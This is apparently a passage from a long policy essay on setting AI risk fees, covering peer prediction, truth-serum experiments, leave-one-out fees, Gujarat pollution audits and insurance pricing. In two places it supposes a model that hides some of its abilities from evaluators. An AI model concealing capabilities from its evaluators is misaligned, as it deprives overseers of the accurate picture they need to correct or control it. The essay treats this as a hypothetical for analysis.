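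The side payments can cost less than the lies they prevent. The organiser saves at least a fraction P(fast) − 1/(n × ρ) of what it would spend if everybody complained and collected the full refund. With the numbers above, that is 50% − 10%, or 40%. If everybody were honest without being paid, the saving would be 50%.

### The honest minority

Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is universal lying. If all 50 respondents answer "safe", every answer matches, but the side payment is b × (1/1 − 1), or zero, because the share of "safe" answers is 100%. A respondent that answered differently would match nobody and give up $80 million. Everyone who keeps lying collects the whole of G, more than honest respondents get. Goel and colleagues prove that the organiser can't pay honest respondents more than these liars get without spending more than universal lying would have cost it.

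Unlike a score based on other experts' answers, a score based on the outcome doesn't depend on what other people do. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) advises against peer methods wherever someone can check the truth.

A few respondents who always tell the truth are enough to break the lying equilibrium, provided the organiser raises the scale. The others need only believe that some respondents are honest, without knowing which ones. Suppose 10% of respondents are honest and the rest always answer "safe". A "danger" answer is then rare, so it pays well when it matches. The value of ρ falls from 0.2 to about 0.105, and the required scale rises from $400 million to $760 million.

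The scale is a small fraction of what a reward could cost. Only about 5% of answers would now be "danger", so a developer that answered "danger" and found a match would collect 19 times the scale, or about $14 billion. If it found no match, which would happen about 94% of the time, it would owe $760 million. As the honest minority shrinks, the reward becomes larger and rarer, and the promise to pay it eventually becomes hard to believe.

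Trout's plan to outnumber the developers with independent experts would help a lot, because if most of the panel is honest, the prize for a matching warning stays close to the scale.

The side payments save money only if enough respondents would otherwise have lied. In the example, the guaranteed saving is about 27% when 10% of respondents are honest. If most were honest anyway, the organiser could spend more on side payments than it recovered.

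The simulations used measurements of 5,825 web services by 339 trusted testers. Goel and colleagues counted a response within one second as good, and about 84% of the measurements met that standard. They ran a second version using data speeds, 78% of which were good. They drew groups of testers at random and calculated what the refunds and side payments would have cost if the testers had been self-interested. With about 40 respondents per service, the saving came close to the best possible. The saving fell when only 90%, 67% or 50% of respondents answered truthfully, but was still significant at 90%.

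The simulations therefore tested the cost of the scheme and not whether anyone would be honest, since nobody in them chose between the truth and a refund. The data also make the method look better than it would for AI, because a regulator will never have thousands of similar questions or hundreds of people measuring the same thing.

### Diluting one developer's answer

Most of the reduction came from the division by n. Suppose the agency sets a developer's fee from the average of 50 answers, one of them the developer's own. Reporting 0.1% instead of 0.5% then lowers the average by 0.008 percentage points and the developer's fee by $80 million instead of $4 billion. Every stake falls by the same factor of 50, so even a score based on the outcome would have a minimum stake of $20 billion instead of $1 trillion.

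This depends on developers acting alone. If ten of the 50 respondents were developers and all ten understated the risk by 0.4 points, each would save $800 million. It also depends on the fee rising smoothly with the average. If a model could go on sale only when the average was below some threshold, one answer would usually change nothing, but in a close case it would decide whether a release worth $2 billion went ahead, and the developer's gain wouldn't be divided by 50. Goel and colleagues were already studying thresholds and reported that they "lead to different results".

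Averaging also weakens the effect of an honest report. Suppose the developer knows something alarming and honestly reports 0.5% when everyone else says 0.1%. Its fee rises by $80 million, 2% of the dollar value of the extra danger. The other 98% would have to come from the other 49 answers, which can't reflect a danger that only the developer has seen.

### What nobody else knows

Peer scoring also fails when only the developer can see the evidence. Suppose a developer's own tests reveal that its new model hides some of its abilities from evaluators, and the developer raises its own risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. If no outsider could have noticed, the developer expects the same answers from the experts as before, so no stake, however large, will make it report the higher estimate.

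An expert usually has some chance of learning of the problem. Suppose an expert who knew would call the developer risky 75% of the time, and one who didn't know would do so 25% of the time. The shift in the probability of being called risky is then half the chance that the expert finds out.

| Chance that an expert finds out | Shift (v) | Smallest stake if the developer's answer alone sets its fee | Smallest stake if its answer is one of 50 |
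|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | $8 billion | $160 million |
| 10% | 0.05 | $80 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | 0.005 | $800 billion | $16 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | $8 trillion | $160 billion |

A score based on the outcome needs the smaller stake when the chance is below about 0.8%. A catastrophe depends on the danger itself, whether or not anybody else knows about it.

So peer scoring needs the smallest stakes when the panel could have answered the question without the developer. *Divide and Confer* (2025) similarly finds that cross-checking in general works best when each person's information is "largely dispensable". When people's information doesn't overlap, the paper uses the decision rule to discourage exaggeration. In its example, two people each want a proposal accepted. The decision-maker accepts less readily when both reports are as favourable as possible, so each person is afraid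 to exaggerate in case the other does too. A regulator could similarly examine a model more closely when every report on it is glowing, though this would sometimes delay safe models.

The most direct remedy is to let an outside expert see the developer's test results, though not necessarily every time. If inspectors examined the records of one developer in ten and always recognised the problem, the shift would be 0.1 and the stake $40 billion. The stake would be much smaller if the developer's answer were diluted too. But the developer controls which tests it runs and what it writes down, and a larger stake gives it more reason to keep bad news out of the records.

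Constant answers are also a danger when scores don't depend on what people have seen. *Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 paper on using language models for economic theory, describes a failed attempt to make graders honest by basing their pay on their peers' marks. The paper attributes the failure to a score that was statistically independent of what each grader had seen, so a grader would do at least as well by giving everyone the same mark.

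### A scale the regulator can't compute

The formulas for the stake all contain the shift, or ρ, which the regulator has to estimate, and small errors can matter. *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings's follow-up to their plumber paper, calculates the cheapest payments for customers who think a product is good with 80% probability. Under those payments, a customer who put the probability at 82% and got a bad product would gain by praising it.

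Miller and colleagues had suggested also asking people for their prior beliefs. Jurca and Faltings show that a customer who states hers after trying the product can lie about them. She could double her expected gain by claiming she had given the product only an 11% chance of being good. Asking before the purchase would prevent this, but someone would have to collect the beliefs every time. Jurca and Faltings preferred to make the payments large enough to work for a range of beliefs. Covering beliefs within ten percentage points of the organiser's raised the cost about tenfold, partly because the constraints they used were stricter than necessary.

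A large and varied panel also reduces the problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when respondents start from different beliefs, provided the panel is large and its beliefs are representative. A liar then can't tailor an answer to particular people. But few people know enough about frontier models to join such a panel, and many of them work for the developers.

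The theory also doesn't fit a respondent that knows more than it can report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studied yes-or-no surveys of people whose private opinions are more finely graded than the two answers allow. In that setting, most of the equilibria that earlier work had found in several well-known methods disappear. The stake formula suggests why. If the question is whether the risk exceeds 0.3%, a developer that believes the risk is 0.31% expects almost the same answers from the panel as one that believes it is 0.29%, so the shift between those two beliefs is close to zero.

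Most methods also assume that respondents value money in direct proportion to the amount. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) constructs methods that work for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, which would include a cautious company. These methods don't automatically work for a company that also saves on its fee, because the fee saving isn't part of the score.

An auction designer who doesn't know how bidders' values are correlated can learn it from a modest number of samples, according to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014). A regulator would also need samples, in this case honest answers to similar questions given before the fee existed. Years of expert surveys without stakes might provide these, though they wouldn't include a developer's most secret findings.

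The truth serum appealed to Trout because the organiser doesn't have to know how the respondents' opinions are related. But without knowing that, Trout can't say how large "dramatically" is. In the earlier survey of 100 experts, a respondent who thought the risk was high expected to score 0.37 points more by admitting it. If admitting it costs her $80 million, the scale must be at least $216 million a point, and if it costs $4 billion, about $11 billion a point. But the 0.37 came from made-up figures for what each camp predicted. If the real advantage were 0.04, the $4 billion cost would require a scale of $100 billion a point. A regulator that had set the scale at $11 billion would get low answers from the developers, and couldn't tell from those answers alone whether the risk was low or the scale was too small.

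## What happened when experiments paid people both to lie and to tell the truth?

In the imaginary survey of 100 experts, honesty scored 0.37 points higher than lying, but nobody knows whether a real survey would show as large a gap. Laboratory experiments can measure this gap. Trout cites experiments by Weaver and Prelec in support of his programme. Their design resembles his problem because some participants could earn money both by lying and by telling the truth.

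### Ten cents for each false claim

Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people at two universities a list of 72 names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. Twenty-four of the items were invented, and the researchers didn't warn anyone. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item was exaggerating, careless or honestly mistaken. Participants also guessed what share of the others would claim to recognise each item, as the truth serum requires.

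Every participant had a chance to win $25. In half the groups, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won the prize, and in the other half, a randomly chosen third won it. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

| Group | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 58% | 20% |
| Random prize, plus 10 cents a claim | 71% | 42% |
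| Truth-serum prize | 57% | 14% |
| Truth-serum prize, plus 10 cents a claim | 57% | 14% |

The 10-cent payment doubled the rate of false claims when the prize was random but made no difference when the prize depended on truth serum scores. People under the truth serum still claimed as many real items as the first group did, so the scoring hadn't just made them cautious.

A participant who claimed all 24 invented items would have earned $2.40. The prize was worth $8.33 on average, about 3.5 times as much. But participants couldn't tell an invented name from a real one they had never heard of, so the practical way to cheat was to claim everything. The average person in the last group claimed 30.3 items and would have earned another $4.17 by claiming all 72, which is half the average value of the prize. Even this comparison overstates the incentive to be honest, because a cheater loses the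 full $8.33 only if cheating reduces the chance of winning from one in three to zero.

Weaver and Prelec chose these sums so that anyone who believed in the scoring would do better by being honest. Their results therefore show that people respond to a reward about twice the size of the temptation, but not how much smaller the reward could have been and still worked.

In the last group, claiming an invented item scored −0.93 points on average and denying it scored +0.27, a gap of 1.2 points. If a question about AI risk produced the same gap, deterring a lie worth $4 billion would take a reward of $3.3 billion per point, instead of the $11 billion calculated from the made-up survey. The gap was this large because participants expected other people to claim invented items roughly two and a half times as often as they did. There is no particular reason to think AI experts would misjudge one another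 by as much.

A truth-serum prize would also have rewarded lying in the group that earned 10 cents a claim without one. When Weaver and Prelec scored that group's answers afterwards, claiming an invented item received +0.23 and denying it +0.08. False claims had been more common than the group predicted, perhaps because people who exaggerated didn't expect others to do the same.

This is a problem for a regulator if developers are already understating their risks when it runs its first survey. In the second experiment, Weaver and Prelec started each group's scores with the answers of ten volunteers who had no money at stake. A regulator could do the same with independent experts.

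### Feedback and an oath

The second experiment paid participants directly for their score, at $1.50 a point, and showed them their earnings after every item. It used 60 items, including 20 invented ones, and raised the payment for each claim to 25 cents. Among people paid to exaggerate, the truth serum cut false claims from 55% of the invented items to 16%. Someone who claimed every item would have averaged 8 cents an item, while the group averaged 35 cents.

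False claims in that group fell by about 18 percentage points between the first item and the last, so participants seem to have learned from the payments not to exaggerate. A developer that answered one question a year would need 60 years to get as much practice, although its advisers could work out the formula on the first day.

Weaver and Prelec also tested whether people were responding to the payments or only to the announcement, which described a truth-scoring method that an MIT professor had published in *Science*. They paid 27 more people by the same scores without explaining the scores or asking for honesty. In the last quarter of the questionnaire, these people made fewer false claims than the second experiment's control group. This is decent evidence that the payments themselves worked, but the sample was tiny and nobody in it was also paid to lie.

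Another experiment compared the truth serum with an oath. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed, and one group signed an oath first. That group claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth-serum group. The experiment had no group without either treatment, so the oath may have helped a little. But 52% is close to the 55% claimed by people in the second experiment who had sworn nothing and earned more per claim. Unlike a false report to a government, breaking this oath carried no penalty.

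### Coins and dice

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method on thousands of online workers in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Nobody could check a particular flip, but about 50% of honest reports should be tails. In the control group, 43% of reported flips were tails. The share was 47% among workers who were told that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would each win 50 cents.

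The reward was much larger relative to the temptation than in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment. Reporting five heads paid 5 cents, which was 2.5 cents more than an honest worker made on average from the coin flips. The reward was worth 16.7 cents on average, nearly seven times the gain from lying, yet it removed only a little over half of the shortfall in reported tails.

The ratio may not mean much here, because a coin flip is a poor test of the truth serum. The method works when people can infer something about others' answers from their own, and a fair coin flip gives no information about other people's flips. If everybody reports honestly and predicts 50% heads, "heads" and "tails" both score ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, so a lie scores as well as the truth and a larger prize doesn't change that. The workers' predictions did rise with the number of heads they reported, which Frank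 and colleagues take as support for the method's central assumption. But that would also happen if people who lied expected others to lie.

So the improvement probably came from the announcement. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may alone explain the results for workers who never saw their scores. They tested this with dice, paying a cent for each point on five rolls. Some workers saw the current score for each possible answer before they chose. Their reports looked the most honest of the three groups, but the improvement over workers who had only heard about the algorithm wasn't statistically significant. All three groups reported higher totals than fair dice would produce. The threat would have even less effect on a developer whose staff could check whether the algorithm detected anything.

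A third experiment let workers set their own pay, from 10 cents to $1, for a 20-question quiz on American state capitals, which is a little like letting a developer choose its fee. Fewer workers asked for the full dollar when a truth-serum prize of $1.50 went to the top third. But nobody knows what an honest price would have been, so the workers may just have become more modest rather than more honest.

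### When there is no payment for lying

In the best-known use of the truth serum, participants had other reasons to lie. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked more than 2,000 psychologists about practices ranging from reporting only the studies that "worked" to falsifying data. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay individuals for their scores, so they told some respondents that honest answers would bring a larger donation to charity, as The Psychologist explains. These respondents admitted to more, especially practices they thought hard to defend.

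That is encouraging, since the reward went to somebody else. But John and her colleagues had to assume that more admissions meant more honest answers. Their respondents were also anonymous, which a developer can't be if the government is going to bill it.

Weaver and Prelec's last experiment had a better benchmark, a binding vote. They asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency. In the binding vote 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. With truth-serum payments, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%, close to the binding result.

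Two later studies found no such benefit. Both were registered reports, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 706 people for their opinions on seven philosophical and moral questions. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of them. This time it did not significantly change the answers to any, although one question narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.007006, against a limit of 0.007).

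In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten uncomfortable statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to bring out more agreement, but average agreement fell from 25 to about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying half of the bonus midway through, to show that the money was real, didn't help. The truth serum may have made people more anxious to look good, or Neville and Williams may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing, as they acknowledge. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support using the method in applied psychology.

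Neither study contradicts Weaver and Prelec, because neither paid anyone to give a false answer or could check the answers against the truth. If most people were already honest, the truth serum had little to correct. The bonuses were also small, at £1 or less. But the failures make it harder to believe that the method works wherever someone announces it.

### Scoring against what happens

Experiments on outcome scoring are less encouraging. Armantier and Treich had already found that larger payments and a stake in the event both distort reports. In the 2013 version of their work, they also let people hedge by taking a second action that could offset the risk in their score. They found "complex distortions" in the reports and doubted that scoring rules could recover truthful beliefs in realistic settings.

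Suppose an insurer would cover any bill that a developer might owe after a catastrophe, for 0.1 cents per dollar of cover. The developer could then hedge by swapping its uncertain score payments for a certain sum, equal to 99.9% of the quiet-year payment plus 0.1% of the catastrophe payment. Under a proper scoring rule, that sum is highest when the developer reports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, whatever it believes. The regulator would learn the insurer's price but nothing about the developer's own estimate. No insurer sells AI developers that much cover today, so this would become a problem only if the market grew.

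The lottery that removes the effect of risk aversion has also done badly in the laboratory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular version in which a quadratic score sets the chance of winning $8. They told students the true probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one and asked them to report it. If the probability was 80%, a student who reported 80% had an 84% chance of winning and a student who reported 70% had an 83% chance, so the false report cost about 8 cents on average.

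One group learned that honesty gave the best chance of winning and also saw the exact odds for each report. These students often gave false reports, usually shifted toward 50%. Students who didn't see the odds gave far fewer false reports, and their errors had no consistent direction. A third group began without the odds and saw feedback on them after each round. False reports were rare in this group at first but eventually became as common as in the first.

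The students understood the question, since most of those who hadn't seen the odds answered it properly. Seeing the odds tempted students to misreport. Reporting 70% instead of 80% reduced the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn was red, but raised it from 36% to 51% if it was blue. That looks like a good trade to someone who forgets that blue is four times less likely. A calculator that combined the two chances stopped reports from drifting towards 50%, but false reports remained common. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked students to choose among the lotteries, most failed to pick the best one.

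For a rare event, a drift towards 50% means overstating the risk. A developer that believed its risk was 0.5% and reported 5% would reduce its chance of the prize by only 0.2 percentage points, an average loss of 1.6 cents on an $8 prize or $16 million on an $8 billion one. But the higher report would also raise its fee by $45 billion, so no developer would drift upwards. The students' willingness to ignore a small average loss is still bad news, because a reward that barely changes near the truth is equally weak against a push to understate the risk.

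Hiding the odds worked in the laboratory, but a government could hardly charge billions of dollars under a secret formula. If it tried, developers would learn the formula from their bills, as the third group did.

### From dollars to billions

If the two-to-one ratio in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment held for companies, a developer that could save $4 billion by lying would need a prize worth $8 billion on average to tell the truth. If a third of the developers won, each winner would collect $24 billion. The honest fee in the running example is only $5 billion, so the government would pay out more than it collected even in a year without a catastrophe. If the developer's answer were one of 50 that set the fee, the saving would fall to $80 million and the prize to $480 million for each winner. The government could afford that, provided the other respondents can see some of what the developer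 sees.

The ratio might not hold for companies, because students and online workers hold back from lying even when nothing stops them. People who earned 10 cents a claim without a truth-serum prize claimed, on average, only 43 of the 72 items, passing up $2.89 each. In the coin experiment's control group, workers reported about six in seven of their tails, though each honest report cost them a cent. A company has shareholders to answer to and might show less restraint. But a lie by a company usually involves several people, any of whom could become a whistleblower.

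Advisers would also change the results. A company's analysts wouldn't be confused by a pair of lotteries, but they would find the small, profitable understatements that a student wouldn't bother to look for. Weaver and Prelec's participants could only say whether they recognised a name, whereas a developer reports a number and can understate it slightly.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how people respond to losses. Most of the rewards were prizes, and in the unexplained version of the truth serum, Weaver and Prelec promised that nobody's total earnings would be negative. Under the schemes in the earlier sections, a developer could owe billions of dollars because of its score, so it might withdraw or challenge the score in court. Nobody in these experiments had any reason to do either.

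Finally, the participants knew the answer they were hiding. A student knows whether she has heard of a name, and a worker has just seen how the coin landed. A developer's staff may disagree about the risk by a factor of ten, and its executives have an incentive to believe the lowest estimate. Weaver and Prelec warn that some false answers are unconscious and may persist despite large rewards for honesty. If a chief executive has persuaded herself that the risk is 0.1%, she will expect to earn the most by reporting 0.1%, even under a perfect scoring rule.

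## Can a developer's fee be set without using its own report?

The rewards for honesty have to be large because a developer's own report lowers its own bill. Trout's second remedy cuts that connection. When the agency calculates a developer's fee, it ignores that developer's answer and uses everybody else's. With n respondents, this leave-one-out fee is

L × (the sum of everyone else's reports) / (n − 1)

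Second-price auctions use a similar trick. The winner pays the highest losing bid, so she can't lower her price by shading her own.

### Five developers and 45 experts

Suppose developer A, four other developers and 45 outside experts each report the chance that a model of a certain size causes a catastrophe this year. They all believe the chance is 0.5%, and the highest they are allowed to report is 2%.

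| Reports | A's fee | Each rival's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |
| A alone reports 0.1% | $5.00 billion | $4.92 billion |
| A alone reports 2% | $5.00 billion | $5.31 billion |
| All five developers report 0.1% | $4.67 billion | $4.67 billion |
| All five developers report 2% | $6.22 billion | $6.22 billion |

Nothing A reports changes its own fee. If the agency had averaged all 50 answers, A would have saved $80 million by reporting 0.1%.

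The five developers could still save money by acting together, since each pays $327 million less if they all report 0.1%. Trout called this a prisoner's dilemma and expected any such agreement to collapse. But a developer that breaks the agreement doesn't lower its own fee, whereas a member of an ordinary cartel can make money by cheating. If developers care only about their own fees, the agreement should therefore be easier to sustain than an ordinary cartel, and the programme would depend heavily on Trout's fines for collusion.

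A developer that profits from its competitors' costs has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Suppose every extra dollar that A's four rivals pay is worth ten cents to A. By reporting 2%, A adds about $1.2 billion to their bills and gains $122 million, which is more than it could have saved by understating the risk under the plain average. The agency could instead use the median of the other developers' reports, so that a report of 2% would have no more effect than one just above the median. But the agency would then also ignore a lone warning that is right.

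### Good news gets out

A developer's leave-one-out fee does not reflect what only that developer knows. Suppose A alone has discovered that its new model hides some of its abilities, and it honestly reports 0.5% while the other 49 respondents still report 0.1%. A's fee stays at $1 billion, and each of its rivals pays $82 million more, even though A's warning was about its own model.

The agency could prevent this by asking a separate question about each developer. But A's answer about itself would then affect no one's fee, and no fee would reflect the danger.

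The fee still gives developers some reason to be careful. The earlier safety measure, which costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, would pay for itself if the other respondents' estimates reflected at least a quarter of that reduction. A would therefore want to show them evidence that its model had become safer, which would be a better use of its time than understating the risk in its own survey answer.

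A developer would have reason to show the experts tests that went well, but not tests that went badly. The experts could correct for this by assuming the worst about any developer that withheld its results, as buyers do with a used car whose owner won't let a mechanic look at it. But that works only for tests the experts know about, such as those the government requires.

### Where the report still counts

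A's report can still affect its fee by influencing the other respondents. Suppose A announces its estimate of 0.1%, and each of the 45 experts starts at 0.5% and moves 5% of the way towards A's estimate. A's fee falls by $184 million, more than twice the reduction from its own answer under the plain average. The agency can keep the survey answers secret, but it can hardly stop a developer from publishing reassuring research.

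The government might also use the survey to make industry-wide rules, which can't leave out the answers of everyone they apply to. Suppose it will tighten testing requirements, costing each developer $2 billion, if the average of all 50 answers reaches some level. A thinks the average is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.2 percentage points of that level. By reporting 0.1% instead of 0.5%, A lowers the average by 0.008 points. This gives it a 2% chance of changing the decision, worth $40 million. If all five developers did the same, the chance would be 10%, worth $200 million to each of them.

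Those sums are far below $4 billion, and a modest score could outweigh them. In the earlier example where an expert's answer was moderately linked to the developer's belief, deterring a lie worth $40 million would take a stake of $400 million. Even with the leave-one-out fee, developers would still have a reason to understate risk, because a plaintiff could use a high estimate as evidence in a lawsuit.

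### Drawing lots

The agency could keep some of the developer's private knowledge by using its report occasionally. Once all the reports are in, the agency draws lots. With probability q, it bills the developer at its own report, L × r. Otherwise, it charges the leave-one-out fee. Understating the risk then saves the developer

q × L × (p − r)

on average. The temptation and the score needed to outweigh it both shrink by the factor q. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the best understatement falls from L/(2b) to qL/(2b).

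| Chance that the agency uses the report (q) | Average saving from reporting 0.1% instead of 0.5% | Smallest stake, scored on the outcome | Smallest stake, scored on an expert's answer (moderate link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 billion | $1 trillion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $400 million | $100 billion | $4 billion |
| 1% | $40 million | $10 billion | $400 million |

When q is 10%, the outcome stake is $100 billion, about as much as the government could hope to collect from a very rich developer.

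The second column shows the cost of this, which is the average extra fee an honest developer pays for a danger nobody else has noticed. At a q of 1%, that fee covers $40 million of the $4 billion. The limit on the net charge applies to averages, so using a lottery doesn't avoid it.

The agency has to pay the score every year, whether or not it uses the report to set the fee. If it paid only in the years when it used the report, the expected reward for honesty would shrink in proportion to the expected gain from understating risk, and the scale of the reward would have to be as large as before. The agency must also draw lots after the reports come in, because a developer that knew the result in advance could report honestly only when its report would not affect its fee.

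Lotteries are harder to defend for release decisions. Boutilier mentions a policy that picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's value to the decision-maker and a higher λ makes the better option more likely to be picked. Suppose the regulator is indifferent between releasing and not releasing a model at a risk of 1%, and each additional 0.1 percentage points of risk makes release $1 billion worse. Under the earlier fixed cut-off, a developer that believed the risk was 1.1% could secure a release worth $2 billion to it by reporting just under 1%. With λ at 1 per billion dollars, the regulator would release a model reported at 1.1% about 27% of the time and one reported at 1% half the time, so the same lie would be worth about $460 million. With λ at 0.2, the lie would be worth only $100 million, but the regulator would also release a model reported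 at 2% about one time in eight.

No regulator would keep to the lottery's decision if a developer itself put the risk at 2%. Officials would step in, and developers would expect them to. A developer with an alarming estimate would then gain as much as ever by hiding it.

### A secret formula

Officials could instead refuse to explain how they use the reports. Boutilier notes that this, like hiding the release cut-off, weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

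A developer's incentive to understate its risk depends on how much it thinks its own report affects the fee. Suppose the agency gives the developer's report a secret weight, w, and gives the other reports the rest. A developer that guesses w is 10% expects to save $400 million by reporting a risk of 0.1%, even if w is actually zero. An agency that ignores the developer's report would therefore do better to announce this and let an outsider check the calculation.

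The value of w might not stay secret after the first bill anyway. A developer that reported 0.1%, and knew that the other developers' reports averaged 0.5%, could work out from a bill of $4.9 billion that w was 2.5%.

### People who don't pay the fee

Boutilier advises consulting people who have little stake in the outcome or whose interests are well aligned. This suggests asking the developer's staff, who know much of what the company knows and don't pay its fee.

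Employees do own shares in the developer. Take an employee with $10 million of shares in a developer worth $1.3 trillion. If the company saves $4 billion, her shares gain about $31,000. If a bet needed a stake of $40 billion to keep the company honest, it would need a stake of about $310,000 to keep her honest, or less if the agency averaged her answer with her colleagues'. A government could pay a bonus that large. But she could lose more than that if investors learned of a high estimate, since a 7% fall in the share price, as in the earlier calculation, would cost her $700,000.

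The agency would therefore have to keep staff answers from investors and from the company, since staff could also lose their jobs. Confidentiality is weakest for the most valuable answers. If only six people have seen an alarming test result and the staff's average estimate suddenly rises, the company will probably suspect those six. A company could also confine bad results to a tiny team, or pay everyone a bonus that shrinks when the fee rises. The government could ban the bonus, but it couldn't easily control which staff learn of bad results.

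Outside experts have interests too, and some would gain from overstating the risk. Five honest fees of $5 billion each would raise $25 billion a year, which Trout would spend on safety research. Suppose an academic expects her laboratory to receive 0.01% of the money. By answering 0.9% instead of 0.5%, she adds $82 million to each developer's fee and about $41,000 to her laboratory's budget, a slightly stronger temptation than the employee's.

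The field is also small. Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance start-up where Trout works, and sits on the board of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. His co-founder Rune Kvist used to lead a product team at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. The notes to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an article they wrote with Trout, list these ties. The ties are no reason to doubt anyone's honesty, but a panel that excluded everyone who had them would lose many of the people who understand the subject.

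### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires and pays an outside expert comes from factories in India. In 1996, a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

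Together with the state's pollution regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed the rules in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically within ten days.
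- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit. A developer facing a release threshold would also want its estimate to fall just under the threshold. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit.

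The new rules cut those false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement can't have come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of plants within the limits barely rose. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

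Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

Extra inspections by the government were less effective. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for the research funder 3ie, describes a second experiment that raised inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

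Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state had not begun the on-site repeat readings four years later. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable".

A regulator could use this scheme to check the evidence behind a fee, such as a model's safety tests. It could assign testing organisations to developers at random, pay them from a common pool, and have a second team repeat one test in five. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would surely apply to a company training frontier models. Random assignment also needs enough organisations to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and there would probably be far fewer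 organisations able to test AI models.

An estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to audit than a chimney's emissions, because a second team can repeat an emissions reading but nobody can measure a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The bribes could also be much larger. A developer that stood to save $4 billion could offer a tester $10 million for a favourable report. If the second team exposed one in five false reports, a tester who was caught would have to lose more than $50 million for the penalty to outweigh the bribe. A bonus of a few hundred dollars made a difference in Gujarat, but an AI regulator would probably need the threat of prison.

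### An insurer's price

An insurer that has to pay part of the loss has a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. Suppose a private insurer covers 1% of every dollar of the $1 trillion loss, or $10 billion, and charges the developer $60 million a year. If $10 million of that pays for the insurer's costs and profit, the remaining $50 million implies a risk of 0.5%. The government can then charge 0.5% of the other $990 billion, or $4.95 billion, without asking the developer for a risk estimate.

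American terrorism insurance has a similar split. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the federal programme starts paying once insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears losses worth 20% of its premiums in the covered lines. The Treasury then reimburses 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion and both stop paying. Because insurers bear the other 20%, they have a reason to price the risk carefully. However, the Treasury charges them nothing in advance, so it has never had to set a fee based on their prices.

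It would also have had little chance to check those prices. Webel (2022), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, estimates that insurers had earned $51.9 billion in terrorism premiums over the life of the programme, and no attack had yet led to a federal payment. The insurers may have charged too much or been lucky.

The bigger the insurer's share, the more it loses by getting the price wrong. This is what happens if it quotes a price based on a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 0.5%:

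| Insurer's share of a $1 trillion loss | Insurer's average yearly loss | Developer's yearly saving on the government's fee |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $200,000 | $4 billion |
| $10 billion (1%) | $40 million | $3.96 billion |
| $50 billion (5%) | $200 million | $3.8 billion |
| $200 billion (20%) | $800 million | $3.2 billion |

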